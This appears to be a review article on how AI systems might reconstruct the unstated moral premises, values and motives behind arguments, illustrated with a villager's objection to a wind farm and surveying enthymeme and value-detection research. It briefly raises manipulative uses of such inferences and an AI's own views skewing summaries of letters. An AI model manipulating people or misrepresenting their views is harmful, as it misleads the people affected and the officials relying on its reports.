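# Modelling human reasoning, motives and emotions to interpret the moral assumptions behind an argument

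## What an AI would have to work out about a person's argument

When people argue about what should happen, they usually state some facts and a conclusion but leave out the moral claim that connects them. Listeners fill it in, often without noticing. An AI system that advises people or sorts their objections to a plan has to fill it in too, sometimes from only two sentences. Suppose a villager writes, "We should not get the wind farm. Nobody here was asked." A moral assumption connects her fact to her demand. A moral assumption is a claim about what is right, good or owed that an argument or its author relies on without stating it. Logicians call an argument with a missing premise or conclusion an enthymeme.

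Speakers often leave out a premise because it seems too obvious to state. But *Implicit premises*, a chapter of an open textbook from the CAUL OER Collective, points out that the missing premise can also be the doubtful one. It gives this example: "Co-sleeping is risky for the baby. So no one should do it." The simplest premise that would complete the argument is that no one should ever put a baby at any risk, which would also rule out driving the baby to the doctor.

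### From "is" to "should"

David Hume (1740) gave the classic statement of the problem in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. He complained that writers on morality begin by saying what is and is not the case, then suddenly put an "ought" in every sentence. They never explain how this new relation could follow from others "entirely different from it". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, most twentieth-century readers took Hume to mean that no "ought" follows from purely factual premises, a thesis now known as Hume's Law. Some interpreters read the passage more modestly, as saying that people first come to tell virtue from vice partly by feeling approval and disapproval, and could not do so by reasoning about facts alone.

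Taken as a rule of logic, the thesis has exceptions. The logician Arthur Prior published a method for constructing them in 1960, and it works on the villager's argument. "Nobody here was asked" entails "Either nobody here was asked or we should not get the wind farm". If the longer sentence counts as moral, a moral conclusion has followed from a factual premise. If it counts as factual, we can add a second factual premise, "Somebody here was asked", and the two together entail the moral conclusion "We should not get the wind farm".

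Pigden (2025), *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Gillian Russell's book of the same name, explains how Russell repaired the law and proved the repaired version. In the standard logic of obligation, "it ought to be that A" is true when A holds in every ideal world, meaning every fully acceptable way things could go. If we keep all the facts fixed and change only which worlds count as ideal, "nobody here was asked" stays true, but "we should not get the wind farm" becomes false as soon as one ideal world has the turbines. The fact can therefore be true while the conclusion is false, so the fact does not entail the conclusion. Russell's theorem makes an exception for conclusions that stay true however one redraws the ideals, which covers the padded sentence as a conclusion. When the padded sentence is instead a premise alongside "somebody was asked", the truth of the premises depends on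 the ideals, so they no longer count as purely factual.

*How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (Searle, 1964) raises a different sort of challenge, with a proposed counterexample based on promising. If the council had promised the village a vote, "nobody here was asked" would report a broken promise, and on Searle's view the council's obligation would follow from the fact that it promised. Critics can reply that this relies on an unstated premise, that people ought to keep their promises. Whichever side is right, an AI interpreting the villager's argument would have to find out about the promise. Even then, the most that follows is that the council ought to have held the vote, and it would take a further step to conclude that there should be no wind farm.

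None of this implies that moral claims are mere opinion. As Pigden notes, Russell's proof also covers inferences from the past to the future, and nobody concludes from it that claims about the future cannot be true. An AI system can therefore look for the villager's moral premise without first deciding whether moral claims are facts.

### Four ways to fill the gap

At least four things might lie behind the villager's two sentences:

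- The people a project affects must consent to it.
- Communities must share the burdens of a public good fairly.
- A community has authority over its land.
- The complaint is a pretext, and she is protecting the price of her house.

The consent principle supplies the missing step in her argument. Nobody asked the villagers, so they never consented, and without their consent the project may not go ahead. But this principle may well be stronger than the one she holds. A council could ask everyone, hear a clear no, and build anyway. If she would accept that, her principle is only that the council must consult people.

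Fair sharing supports her conclusion only if she adds that this village is carrying more than its share. The claim about land raises the question of whose land it is, since the farmer who owns the field may have gladly signed the lease. The land claim would also let the village refuse after losing a region-wide vote, whereas the consent principle might give a say to everyone who needs the electricity.

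The house-price story is a guess about her motives, not a premise of her argument. Adding "I want to protect the price of my house" to her two sentences does not produce a moral argument for stopping the wind farm. The story seems to belong in the list only because listeners tend to wonder about a speaker's principles and motives at the same time.

Real disputes over wind farms contain all of these. Schwenkenbecher (2017), in *What is Wrong with Nimbys*, a philosophical paper on "not in my backyard" protests, discusses the common charge that local opponents are selfish. She also reports that opponents often see themselves as victims of an injustice, because decision-makers have shifted a disproportionate burden onto them without consultation. That complaint combines concerns about consent and fair shares. She adds a possibility not listed above, that the landscape may be irreplaceable to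 the people who live in it, so no payment could make up for its loss. An AI can identify a person's premise without accepting it. Schwenkenbecher argues that an unequal burden alone is not a good enough reason to refuse a wind farm, given what is at stake in the shift to clean energy.

It matters which reading is right because each calls for a different response. A binding vote would answer a demand for consent. Putting turbines in the next valley too might satisfy someone who cares about fair shares, and a guarantee on house prices would help only someone worried about their home's value. If the objection is to losing the view, probably only choosing another site would resolve it.

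### What the argument needs, what she believes, what moves her

An interpreter could be asking what the villager's argument needs for its conclusion to follow, what she believes, or what moves her. The philosopher Robert Ennis separated the first two questions in 1982. *The Problem of Missing Premises* recounts that he distinguished the unstated premises an argument needs from those the arguer implicitly uses.

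The premise a person's argument needs can easily differ from the principle the person holds. To be valid, the villager's argument needs only the premise "if nobody here was asked, we should not get the wind farm", which tells us nothing new about her. She may believe something far more sweeping (nobody may ever build within sight of the village) or more limited (the council must at least hold a meeting before it approves anything this large). Either principle would support her conclusion, and we cannot deduce from her two sentences which one she holds. To find out, we have to ask her or see what she says about other cases.

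A person may also believe in one reason but act on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour. A corrupt minister might accept that reason but act because her husband owns a low-sugar drinks company. The villager may likewise sincerely think that councils should ask people first, yet have written her letter because of her house. She may not know this herself, in which case her letter is a rationalisation, because it gives reasons for a judgment she reached in some other way.

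A woman who complains that the council built next to residents without asking them may be motivated by worry about house prices, but that doesn't make her argument bad. If councils must ask people before building next to them, this council did wrong, whatever her motive for complaining. A system that discounts her complaint about consent because it detects her worry about house prices is wrongly judging her argument by her motives.

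A person's motive may also rest on a false belief. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she was unfaithful, although she was not. House prices near the wind farm might not fall at all, but to understand the villager, an AI would need to know what she expects to happen to them, which a property survey would not reveal.

Nor does conduct settle the matter. Schwenkenbecher imagines two towns that between them must host two wind farms if the region is to have clean energy, and describes three kinds of opponent. All of them would most like the other town to host both. They differ in what comes next:

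| Opponent | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | no wind farms | one in each town | both in her own town |
| Weak | one in each town | both in her own town | no wind farms |
| Ambivalent | one in each town | no wind farms | both in her own town |

All three could sign the same petition. The ambivalent opponent is the hardest to read. She would rather give up clean energy than have the only wind farm in her town, and she sincerely feels that arrangement is unjust. But she is content for the other town to have the only one. So she can argue for fair shares and mean it, although she acts on that principle only when she stands to lose. Asking an opponent whether she would accept one wind farm in each town might help identify the strong opponent, who is the only one of the three to prefer having none, but it would not separate the weak opponent from the ambivalent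 one.

### Some terms

A *value* is something a person treats as worth pursuing or protecting, such as fairness or security, and so as a source of reasons. Values are broader than moral assumptions. The villager may care about fairness, but that doesn't fill a gap in her argument until someone turns it into a claim, such as that communities must share burdens fairly. Two people can both value fairness and disagree about that claim.

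A *motive* is what moves a person to act or to take a position, whether or not they state it or know it. A motive can also be a moral reason, as when someone writes to the council because she thinks it wronged her neighbours.

An *emotion*, such as anger, fear or pride, usually involves a feeling, an evaluation of what has happened and an urge to act. The evaluation is the most relevant part here. If the villager is angry that nobody asked, she probably thinks someone has wronged her, whereas if she is anxious, she may be expecting a loss. Hume would have given feeling a larger role, since he held that we find an act's wrongness only when we look inward and notice our own disapproval.

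*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to other people and use them to predict what those people will do. People use it all the time, such as when they guess that the villager would drop her objection after a vote. A *large language model* is a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what text comes next. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Today's chatbots run on these models, so when someone asks an AI what the villager is assuming, a large language model normally produces the answer.

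### Two numbers for scoring the answers

To test a system, researchers usually need people to label texts first. These annotators may disagree, and some of their agreement will be luck. *Kappa* corrects for the luck. Say two annotators each read ten letters about the wind farm and mark whether the writer appeals to fairness. Both say yes to four letters and no to another four, and they split on the remaining two, with each saying yes to one of them. They agree on 8 letters in 10, or 0.8. Each said yes half the time, so two people answering at random at those rates would agree on 0.5 of the letters. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

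(0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters most when a label is rare. If the two annotators had each said yes to only one of the 10 letters, and chosen different letters, they would still have agreed on 8 of the 10. But chance agreement would have been 0.82, so kappa would have been slightly below zero.

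The *F1 score* compares a system's answers with a set of answers that researchers treat as correct. Suppose 10 letters in a large pile rely on the consent principle. The system flags 8 letters, and 6 of those are right. Its precision, the share of its answers that are right, is 6/8 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of the right answers it found, is 6/10 = 0.6. F1 combines the two:

2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6) ≈ 0.67

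F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a system cannot get a good score by flagging everything. If 10 of 100 letters should be flagged, flagging all 100 would give perfect recall, a precision of 0.1 and an F1 of about 0.18.

Kappa and F1 both depend on the annotators' labels. If two annotators read every letter about consent as a cover for worries about house prices, they would have a kappa of 1, and a system that copied them would have an F1 of 1, even if that reading of the villagers was wrong.

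### Where the task comes up

An adviser has to know what a client is assuming before helping with a decision, and a mediator between the village and the developer needs to know what both sides are assuming. Officials running a public consultation may have thousands of letters like the villager's to sort. If they summarised them all under "house prices" when the writers were asking for a vote, they would misreport most of them.

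Chatbots often have to interpret people's arguments in private conversations. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social dealings with chatbots. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that almost half of the adults in severe psychological distress who use generative AI turn to it for help. People in that position may reveal much more about what motivates them than they would in a letter to the council.

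The same inference can be used to help the villager or against her. A chatbot that has worked out that she cares about consent could state the principle and ask whether she would still hold it if a vote went the other way. That would let her correct the guess or change her mind. Because she said she wanted to be asked, a developer with the same information could stage a consultation whose outcome is already fixed. A developer who had learned that she fears for the price of her house could openly offer her a price guarantee, or could quietly let her believe that the price will fall further if she keeps objecting.

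## Finding the unstated moral premise

The villager's letter, "We should not get the wind farm. Nobody here was asked", is an enthymeme because it does not state what connects its two sentences. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called this connection the *warrant*. In his best-known example, a speaker concludes that Harry is presumably a British subject because he was born in Bermuda. Harry's birthplace is the speaker's evidence. Asking how it supports the conclusion brings out the warrant, that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. Toulmin added that a warrant usually has backing (here, nationality law) and exceptions, such as a child whose parents were both foreigners.

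The villager's warrant probably has exceptions too. She might think a council must ask residents before it approves a large project, unless it is putting up a flood wall in an emergency. An AI that writes down her warrant as a rule without exceptions makes her view seem more extreme than it is.

### Why logic cannot choose the premise

It seems natural to look for whatever premise would make the argument valid. The trouble is that too many premises would. All of these complete the villager's argument, given some obvious background facts:

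- If nobody here was asked, we should not get this wind farm.
- No village should get a wind farm unless someone has asked its residents.
- Nobody should build anything that changes a place without asking the people who live there.
- Nobody should do anything that affects other people without their consent.

The premise at the top, "if nobody here was asked, we should not get this wind farm", is the weakest one that completes the argument. Suppose that adding some premise X to "nobody here was asked" guarantees the conclusion. Then whenever X is true, it is also true that if nobody here was asked, we should not get this wind farm. Every premise that completes the argument therefore implies the one at the top, which only restates the step she already took.

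The other premises are stronger, and she may not believe them. The last would forbid opening a bakery that takes customers from the one across the street. The missing premise must be strong enough to make the argument valid, but any stronger premise would also make it valid.

Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, call this a standard objection to reconstructing arguments by making them valid. They still require validity, to check that no step is missing, but they also require the reconstruction to fit a recognisable *argumentation scheme*, a common pattern of reasoning that holds unless something defeats it. They tell their annotators to reject any "if… then" premise that merely repeats the step.

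In one of their schemes, doing A is wrong, a person did A, and so that person acted wrongly and should be condemned. They found it in an angry tweet whose writer accused someone of forcing a useless vaccine on people and said that this person should go to jail. The unstated premise is that such a mandate is wrong. The same scheme fits the villager's complaint quite well, but its conclusion is that the council acted wrongly, while hers is that there should be no wind farm. To get there she needs another premise, about what should happen to a decision made in the wrong way. A scheme can at least show an interpreter that this second premise is missing.

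### Charity and its cost

Philosophers often choose between the remaining candidates using the *principle of charity*, which means picking the reading that makes the argument most reasonable when someone's words allow several. For the villager, that is probably a rule about consulting people on large projects, with sensible exceptions, rather than the rule that would close the bakery.

Charity protects people who fill in another person's premise from being accused of attacking a straw man, a distorted version of the argument that is easier to refute. Pastor and Oostdijk repeat a warning about this risk from the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and his colleagues.

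But the most reasonable premise may not be the one the person holds. Pastor and Oostdijk give the example of someone who refuses the COVID vaccine because she hopes to have babies one day. They annotate her unstated premise as "vaccines cause infertility". A charitable reader might instead supply "people who want children should be careful with new medicines", which is easier to defend. If she does believe the vaccine would make her infertile, the charitable reader has credited her with a view she does not hold and missed the false belief a doctor would want to discuss with her.

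Speakers may also leave a premise out because listeners would reject it if it were stated. Pastor and Oostdijk describe a study of Italian campaign slogans from 2006. Voters mostly accepted the slogans' suggestion that the Left would bring in property taxes or open the borders, but when pilot versions stated these claims openly, people found them implausible and objected at once. An interpreter who always reads missing premises charitably would miss cases like this.

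An AI's own view of what is reasonable can also skew its interpretation. If it considers consultation sensible and a village veto extreme, it will tend to interpret demands for a veto as requests to be consulted. Officials who read its summary of a thousand letters would then think the villagers' demands were milder than they are.

How charitably to interpret an argument seems to depend on the purpose. Someone deciding whether the wind farm is justified should look for the strongest version of the objection, no matter who holds it. But if the aim is to report what the villager thinks, it should be the version the villager most likely holds, even if it is weaker.

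### From sentences to formulas

Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, combine a language model with a logic program. The language model proposes the missing premises, and the logic program tests whether the claim then follows. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model, DeepSeek v3.2, receives the stated premise and the claim. It writes one, two or three short statements that lead from one to the other. For comparison, it also writes an unhelpful chain that leads to something neutral or to the opposite of the claim.
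2. A parser turns every sentence into a diagram of who does what to whom. The diagram leaves out tense, articles and the difference between singular and plural.
3. A translator turns each diagram into a logical formula. The formula consists of small statements, called atoms, joined by "and" and "not".
4. A matching program compares the atoms in the claim with those in the premises. If two are close enough in meaning, it treats them as the same atom. "Tiger move" and "tiger walk", for example, have a similarity of 0.85, which is above the threshold of 0.6 in that example. Another model checks the matched pairs for contradictions, such as a tiger that is both walking and sleeping.
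5. A solver assumes that the premises are true and the claim is false. If that is impossible, the claim follows.

The villager's argument can go through these steps by hand. Suppose the language model proposes two statements: "The project lacks consent" and "Villages should not get projects that lack consent." The real parser would cut the sentences into smaller pieces, but one letter for each statement is enough to show the logic:

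| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Nobody here was asked. | not A |
| The project lacks consent. | N |
| Villages should not get projects that lack consent. | not (P and N) |
| We should not get the wind farm. | not W |

Here A means that somebody here was asked, P that it is acceptable for a village to get the project, and W that it is acceptable for us to get the wind farm. The formulas do not connect yet, because W appears only in the claim. The matching step compares "village gets project" with "we get wind farm" and, if they are similar enough, replaces W with P, so the claim becomes "not P". The solver then negates the claim, which makes P true. But N is also true, and the third line rules out P and N together. This is a contradiction, so the claim follows.

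The proof does not use the statement "Nobody here was asked." The solver would give the same answer without it, because the language model added "the project lacks consent" as a premise instead of deriving it. A council might dispute that failing to ask people amounts to lacking their consent, but the proof does not include that step.

The matching step also involves an unstated moral judgment. The translator replaces general terms with particular ones, so a principle about villages and projects becomes a statement about one village and one project. The program applies the principle to the wind farm because the wording is similar. But a council's lawyer could accept that some projects need residents' consent and still deny that a wind farm on private land is one of them.

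The solver also has no basis for choosing consent over another principle. Her conclusion follows just as well if the language model proposes "This village carries more than its share" and "Villages carrying more than their share should not get projects". It would also follow from a rule against lowering house prices. The solver can reject premises that don't support her conclusion, but it cannot identify which of the remaining ones is hers.

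### What the pipeline gets right

Feng and Hunter tested the method on two collections of short texts. ARCT contains arguments from online debates, each with one helpful and one unhelpful premise. In one, a person who looks forward to reading comments concludes that comment sections have not failed. The helpful premise is that comment sections are a welcome distraction from work. ANLI contains everyday stories. In one, a piano professor spends the morning drinking coffee and reading, and the missing explanation is that none of her students had a lesson that day.

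They took 250 items from each collection in which the claim was supposed to follow, and counted how often the program found that it did:

| Missing premise supplied | ANLI | ARCT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.276 |
| The collection's own premise | 0.520 | 0.292 |
| One generated statement | 0.624 | 0.480 |
| Two generated statements | 0.660 | 0.496 |
| Three generated statements | 0.716 | 0.560 |

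The generated statements helped a lot. The collection's own premises hardly helped, probably in part because a premise that satisfies a human reader still leaves out steps the program needs. But these figures cover only items where "it follows" was the right answer, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 1. When Feng and Hunter also mixed in the unhelpful chains, the best F1 score for spotting arguments that do follow, with three generated statements, was 0.67 on ANLI and 0.58 on ARCT.

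*Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026), a second paper by the same pair, uses short argumentative texts. The program had to classify whether one statement supports another, contradicts it or is unrelated to it, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Its accuracy was 0.426 without added premises and 0.555 with four generated steps. However, the language model that wrote the steps was told whether to argue for support or for contradiction. The result shows that a model can often connect two statements when it is given the relation between them, which is a weaker ability than working out what the author was arguing for.

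The steps a model adds to connect a reason to its conclusion can also stray from what the writer meant. One text says that landfills are a bad way to handle rubbish because they smell. The model's chain goes from odour to poor decomposition, harmful gases, air pollution, damage to health and finally bad management. The writer may just have meant that nobody should have to live with the smell.

A harder test requires the program to choose between two premises. Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty*, ran this test on all 444 items in the ARCT test set. The original pipeline could not choose on 86.7% of them because it gave both premises the same verdict. It picked the right premise on only 7.4%.

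Feng and Bikakis then replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a score for how strongly the formulas count against the claim. They averaged the score over many possible ways of matching the atoms, instead of using only the best match. Ties fell to 6.9% and correct choices rose to 50.9%. Counting each tie as half a correct choice gives 54.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Yet the small model used to match the atoms did much better without any logic. When it read the sentences directly and judged which premise fitted the claim, it chose correctly on 70% of the items. For now the formulas reduce accuracy, but they produce a record that a person can inspect, which would let the villager or the council's lawyer point to the line they reject.

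### Rebuilding philosophers' arguments

Language models can also attempt the whole task in words. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, July 2026) describes a test based on three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. A language model extracted arguments from the articles and wrote out their premises and conclusions. Experts then discarded about a third of the arguments, for example because the premises did not justify the conclusion.

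Each remaining argument could produce two questions. One required the tested model to supply the conclusion from the premises, and the other required it to supply the premises from the conclusion. The model usually received the source passage as well. Another language model judged which answers matched the reference version.

The twelve models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51. All of them did better at supplying premises than conclusions, by about 0.08 on average. Naming the theory or providing the whole article made little difference.

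Kierans and colleagues suspected that the models might be refusing to engage with theories they disliked, so they read the written reasoning of one model, Claude Opus 4.5. They found no sign of refusal. The model was losing points because of how it presented its answers. Models often listed three to six possible conclusions when the reference had one. If one of five listed conclusions is right, recall is 1 but precision is 0.2, which gives an F1 of 0.33. Models also split single conclusions across several sentences. For example, one reference conclusion was that deception and breaking promises are wrong even when they cause no pain. A model that covered deception in one sentence and promises in another could score zero, because the judge compared each sentence separately with the whole conclusion.

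Kierans and colleagues then tried other instructions on a newer set of five models. Telling a model how many premises to supply helped most. On those questions, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.510 to 0.662, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.519 to 0.679. With the best combination of instructions for each model, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68.

So the low scores partly measured whether a model had guessed what kind of answer the test required. But the higher scores overstate the models' ability, because the researchers picked each model's best format after seeing the results. When they gave every model the same improved instructions, the average rose only from 0.51 to 0.58. The most useful hint was the number of missing premises, which real arguments don't state.

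The judge is another reason for caution, because it is too unreliable for small differences between the scores to mean much. Its kappa with a human grader was about 0.52, which would mean they agreed on 76% of the answers if each had accepted half. Kierans and colleagues chose this judge by checking it on answers from only two models, neither of which was among the five in the follow-up, so it may grade other models more harshly because of their phrasing.

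Nobody has given the same questions to people. A score of 0.67 would be poor if philosophers scored 0.95, but almost as good as the experts if they scored 0.70 because they too split conclusions and word premises differently. Without human scores, the test can show that one instruction works better than another, but not whether any model is good at finding unstated moral premises.

### Several readings of one sentence

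A test with one reference answer suits an encyclopedia article better than a letter from a villager, because the letter is more open to interpretation. In *Interpretation modeling*, Allein, Truşcǎ and Moens (2023) assumed that a sentence may have several acceptable readings and tried to produce a set of them.

The researchers took 2,018 sentences from a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change their minds. In an earlier screening, most annotators had thought that the author of each sentence was implying something about a person's character. At least five readers then rewrote each sentence to make its hidden message explicit, rated their attitude to the author, and noted any character trait the author seemed to imply, such as greed or honesty.

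Even after the screening, readers unanimously found a moral judgment in only 14% of sentences. When they did see a judgment of someone, they often disagreed about whether it was favourable. One author wrote that if a woman is physically unable to give birth, a judge should verify it. A reader interpreted this as "Women should not have autonomy over their own bodies." The author may have believed that, but it goes far beyond a remark about who should check a medical fact.

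The more two readers differed in their attitude to the author and in the judgments they noticed, the more their rewritten sentences differed (a correlation of 0.59). For example, a neighbour who dislikes the villager may well interpret the same two sentences as being about house prices when a friend thinks they are about consent.

Allein and colleagues trained GPT-2 and T5 to imitate this variety. Each model received the sentence with several readers' attitudes and moral judgments, and had to write an interpretation for each reader. Both models are primitive by today's standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The better one copied or barely reworded the original sentence in roughly a quarter of cases. Its interpretations of each sentence varied moderately, but they did not reliably vary more for sentences that had divided human readers more.

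The idea remains more useful than the models. An AI that keeps both "the council must ask us" and "we already carry more than our share" as possible readings, rather than settling on one, has a reason to ask the villager which she means. Pastor and Oostdijk found some support for keeping annotators' disagreements in their work on tweets. Models trained on all the annotators' labels detected enthymemes better than models trained only on the majority label, and the improvement was largest on tweets the annotators had disagreed about.

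Still, a range of readings only shows how readers interpret a text. Allein and colleagues did not ask the Reddit authors what they had meant. Five neighbours could interpret the villager's letter in five ways and all be wrong about what the villager meant.

### From textbook arguments to everyday ones

A model that can reconstruct an argument about hedonism may not be able to identify what the villager is assuming, because it can't have memorised the villager's argument. When Kierans and colleagues removed the source passage from the questions that asked for a conclusion, leaving only the premises, scores barely fell and some rose. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by between 0.13 and 0.27. Kierans and colleagues conclude that the models had already learned these famous arguments in training.

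Another difference is that the encyclopedia passage states the philosopher's reasons, and the model has to pick them out and phrase them well. The villager has written only two sentences, and neither contains the moral premise. Success on the textbook version suggests that a model knows what a moral argument looks like, which it probably has to know before it can fill a gap in one. That knowledge would also help it recognise when a villager is making a familiar argument in her own words. But success on the textbook version does not show that the model can tell which argument she is making.

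Everyday arguments also come mixed with other material. A real letter to the council might mention traffic, bats, a cousin's wedding and the fact that nobody was asked, and the interpreter has to notice which of these matter morally. Philosophers call this ability *moral sensitivity*. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. About a third tested in some way whether models could weigh the morally relevant facts of a case, but in almost every paper the researchers had already picked out those facts when they wrote the scenario. By the survey's count, only one paper made the models find the relevant details in raw material themselves, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information before judging. An AI reading the villager's letter needs both abilities, because a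 two-sentence letter often leaves out information the AI should ask for.

People find everyday enthymemes hard too. Pastor and Oostdijk gave annotators 1,482 tweets about Covid and immigration. For each tweet, the annotators decided whether it contained an argument with a missing part that took a stance on the topic and, if so, wrote out what was missing. Their agreement on whether such a part was missing was 0.516 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. In an early training round, before the researchers tightened the instructions, agreement among three annotators was only 0.018. The annotators managed about seven or eight tweets an hour, and most found more than two hours a day excruciating.

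Part of that disagreement comes from carelessness and fatigue. Pastor and Oostdijk dropped one annotator, whose work deteriorated in streaks, from the training rounds. But some of the disagreement reflects real differences in what people take a tweet to imply. The annotators also sometimes chose the same label for different reasons, which a score based on labels alone would count as agreement.

Researchers can avoid such disagreements by creating the gaps themselves. In *Mind the Gap*, Stahl, Chen and colleagues (2023) deleted important sentences from argumentative essays by learners of English. In an essay on banning smoking in restaurants, the deleted sentence was "Smoking is not healthy to anyone." This cheaply produced about 40,000 examples, each with the student's original sentence as the correct answer. But the sentences students chose to write may be quite unlike those that people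 leave out because they seem too obvious or too awkward to state.

The villager's argument has no deleted sentence to compare a proposed premise with, so the closest thing to a check would be her reaction to other cases. If she doesn't mind when the council builds in the next valley without asking anyone there, the principle she relied on may be narrower than "councils must ask people first".

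## Recognising which values a text expresses

Writing out someone's full moral premise is hard, so many researchers set the easier task of identifying which values from a fixed list a text expresses. Most take the list from one of two psychological theories.

### Moral foundations and Schwartz values

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed, holds that moral judgments draw on several kinds of intuition. The usual list has five, each with an opposite: care (harm), fairness (cheating), loyalty (betrayal), authority (subversion) and sanctity (degradation). Some researchers add liberty (oppression). Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, give an example of each of the five. Grief over children separated from their families at a border expresses care, and a demand for equal access to healthcare expresses fairness. Standing by the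 troops expresses loyalty, respecting your elders expresses authority, and defending marriage as sacred expresses sanctity.

In *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, the theory's supporters offer it as an alternative to reducing all of morality to one value, usually justice or care. Critics reply that five foundations are still too few. In *All Things Being Equal*, Skurka, Jarman-Miller and colleagues (2019) tested two additions, proportionality and equity, on about 3,000 American adults and found both distinct from the original foundations. Haidt and his colleagues have since revised the list themselves. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues used data from 25 populations to split fairness into equality, roughly the idea that everyone should get the same, and proportionality, the idea that people should get what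 they have earned.

Another objection is that the foundations may differ between societies. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* reports that the five-part structure held across 30 societies. But individual survey questions related to the foundations differently in Western and non-Western cultures, so the same sentence may be a good sign of loyalty in one country and a poor one in another.

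Shalom Schwartz, also a psychologist, started from the goals that guide people's lives, whether or not they are moral. His original scheme has ten values in four groups, which Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, summarise like this:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction (thinking and acting independently), stimulation (novelty), hedonism (pleasure) |
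| Self-enhancement | achievement (success through competence), power (status and control) |
| Conservation | security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint under social norms), tradition (inherited customs) |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence (the welfare of people close to you), universalism (the welfare of everyone, and of nature) |

The values in Schwartz's theory form a circle. Neighbours such as security and conformity go together easily, while values on opposite sides tend to compete. The theory treats the circle as a continuum, like a colour wheel, so the borders between values are partly a matter of convention, and a later version divides the same circle into 19 values. This makes it awkward to mark someone wrong for choosing a neighbouring value. The scheme also doesn't list moral claims, so a label may describe a person's motive without identifying her moral assumption.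 For example, someone can want status without thinking that anybody owes it to her.

### What "fairness" leaves out

The villager wrote, "We should not get the wind farm. Nobody here was asked." These are plausible labels for the things that might lie behind her letter, though another labeller could reasonably choose differently:

| Possible reading | Moral foundation | Schwartz value |
|---|---|---|
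| People must consent to projects that affect them | fairness or liberty | self-direction |
| Communities must share burdens fairly | fairness | universalism |
| A community has authority over its land | liberty or loyalty | self-direction or power |
| Nothing could replace the landscape | sanctity | universalism or tradition |
| She is protecting the price of her house | none | security or power |

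The claim about land shows how the name of a value can mislead. The claim contains the word "authority", but in moral foundations theory authority means respect for leaders and traditions, and the villager is defying her council.

The label "fairness" fits both of the first two readings, which call for different remedies. It also names only a value, whereas a premise such as "A council must ask residents before it approves a large project" specifies who has the duty, to whom, what they must do and when.

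Labelling a letter "about fairness" does not show whether the writer supports the turbines. A neighbour who writes, "The next village took six turbines, so we should take ours" is appealing to fairness, as an opponent might. The label also omits which kind of fairness the writer means. Equality might give each village the same number of turbines, whereas proportionality might give more to the villages that use more electricity. Officials who knew only that 600 letters were "about fairness" could not tell whether to hold a vote, move the turbines or build them where they were.

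### From word lists to language models

The earliest systems matched a text against lists of words, counting "unjust" or "cheat", for example, towards fairness. Such a system would probably fail on the villager's letter, since "nobody here was asked" contains no obviously moral word.

Researchers then trained classifiers on texts that people had labelled. *Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction* (2017) compared one of these classifiers with a minimally trained person on 300 tweets. Their F1 scores for care and harm were almost equal, at 0.763 for the classifier and 0.760 for the person. But the person was clearly better at recognising tweets with no moral content, scoring 0.779 against the classifier's 0.692.

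BERT, a language model from 2018 that researchers can train further on their own examples, became the standard tool for recognising values in text. More recently, researchers have described the values to a large language model and asked it which ones apply. *EAVIT* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on one collection of arguments labelled with 20 Schwartz-style values. BERT had an F1 of 0.41, and GPT-4o scored between 0.52 and 0.58, depending on the prompting method. The paper's own system reached 0.69 by combining a small trained model with GPT-4o. The small model labels each text five times. The system accepts the values it picks consistently, drops those it hardly ever picks, and sends only the uncertain ones, about three per text, to GPT-4o with their definitions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may well do better. Other researchers give the system additional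 information, such as the emotion labels in *Taking a SEAT* (2025).

Chetvergov and colleagues gave 20 models 1,000 short Russian texts and asked for the main Schwartz value in each. The models chose the right value 68% of the time on average, and it was among their top three choices 89% of the time. In about half of the errors, the models chose a neighbouring value, twice as often as their general tendency to choose some labels more than others would predict.

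Some of these errors were mostly in one direction. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. As Chetvergov and colleagues point out, this can make a demand for equal access look like an appeal for charity. If the villager were claiming the same right to a say as anyone else, a model that makes this error might report that she wants the council to be kinder to its neighbours. Real letters are probably harder to classify, because the researchers kept only texts that two other models had labelled identically.

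### Do people miss moral content that models catch?

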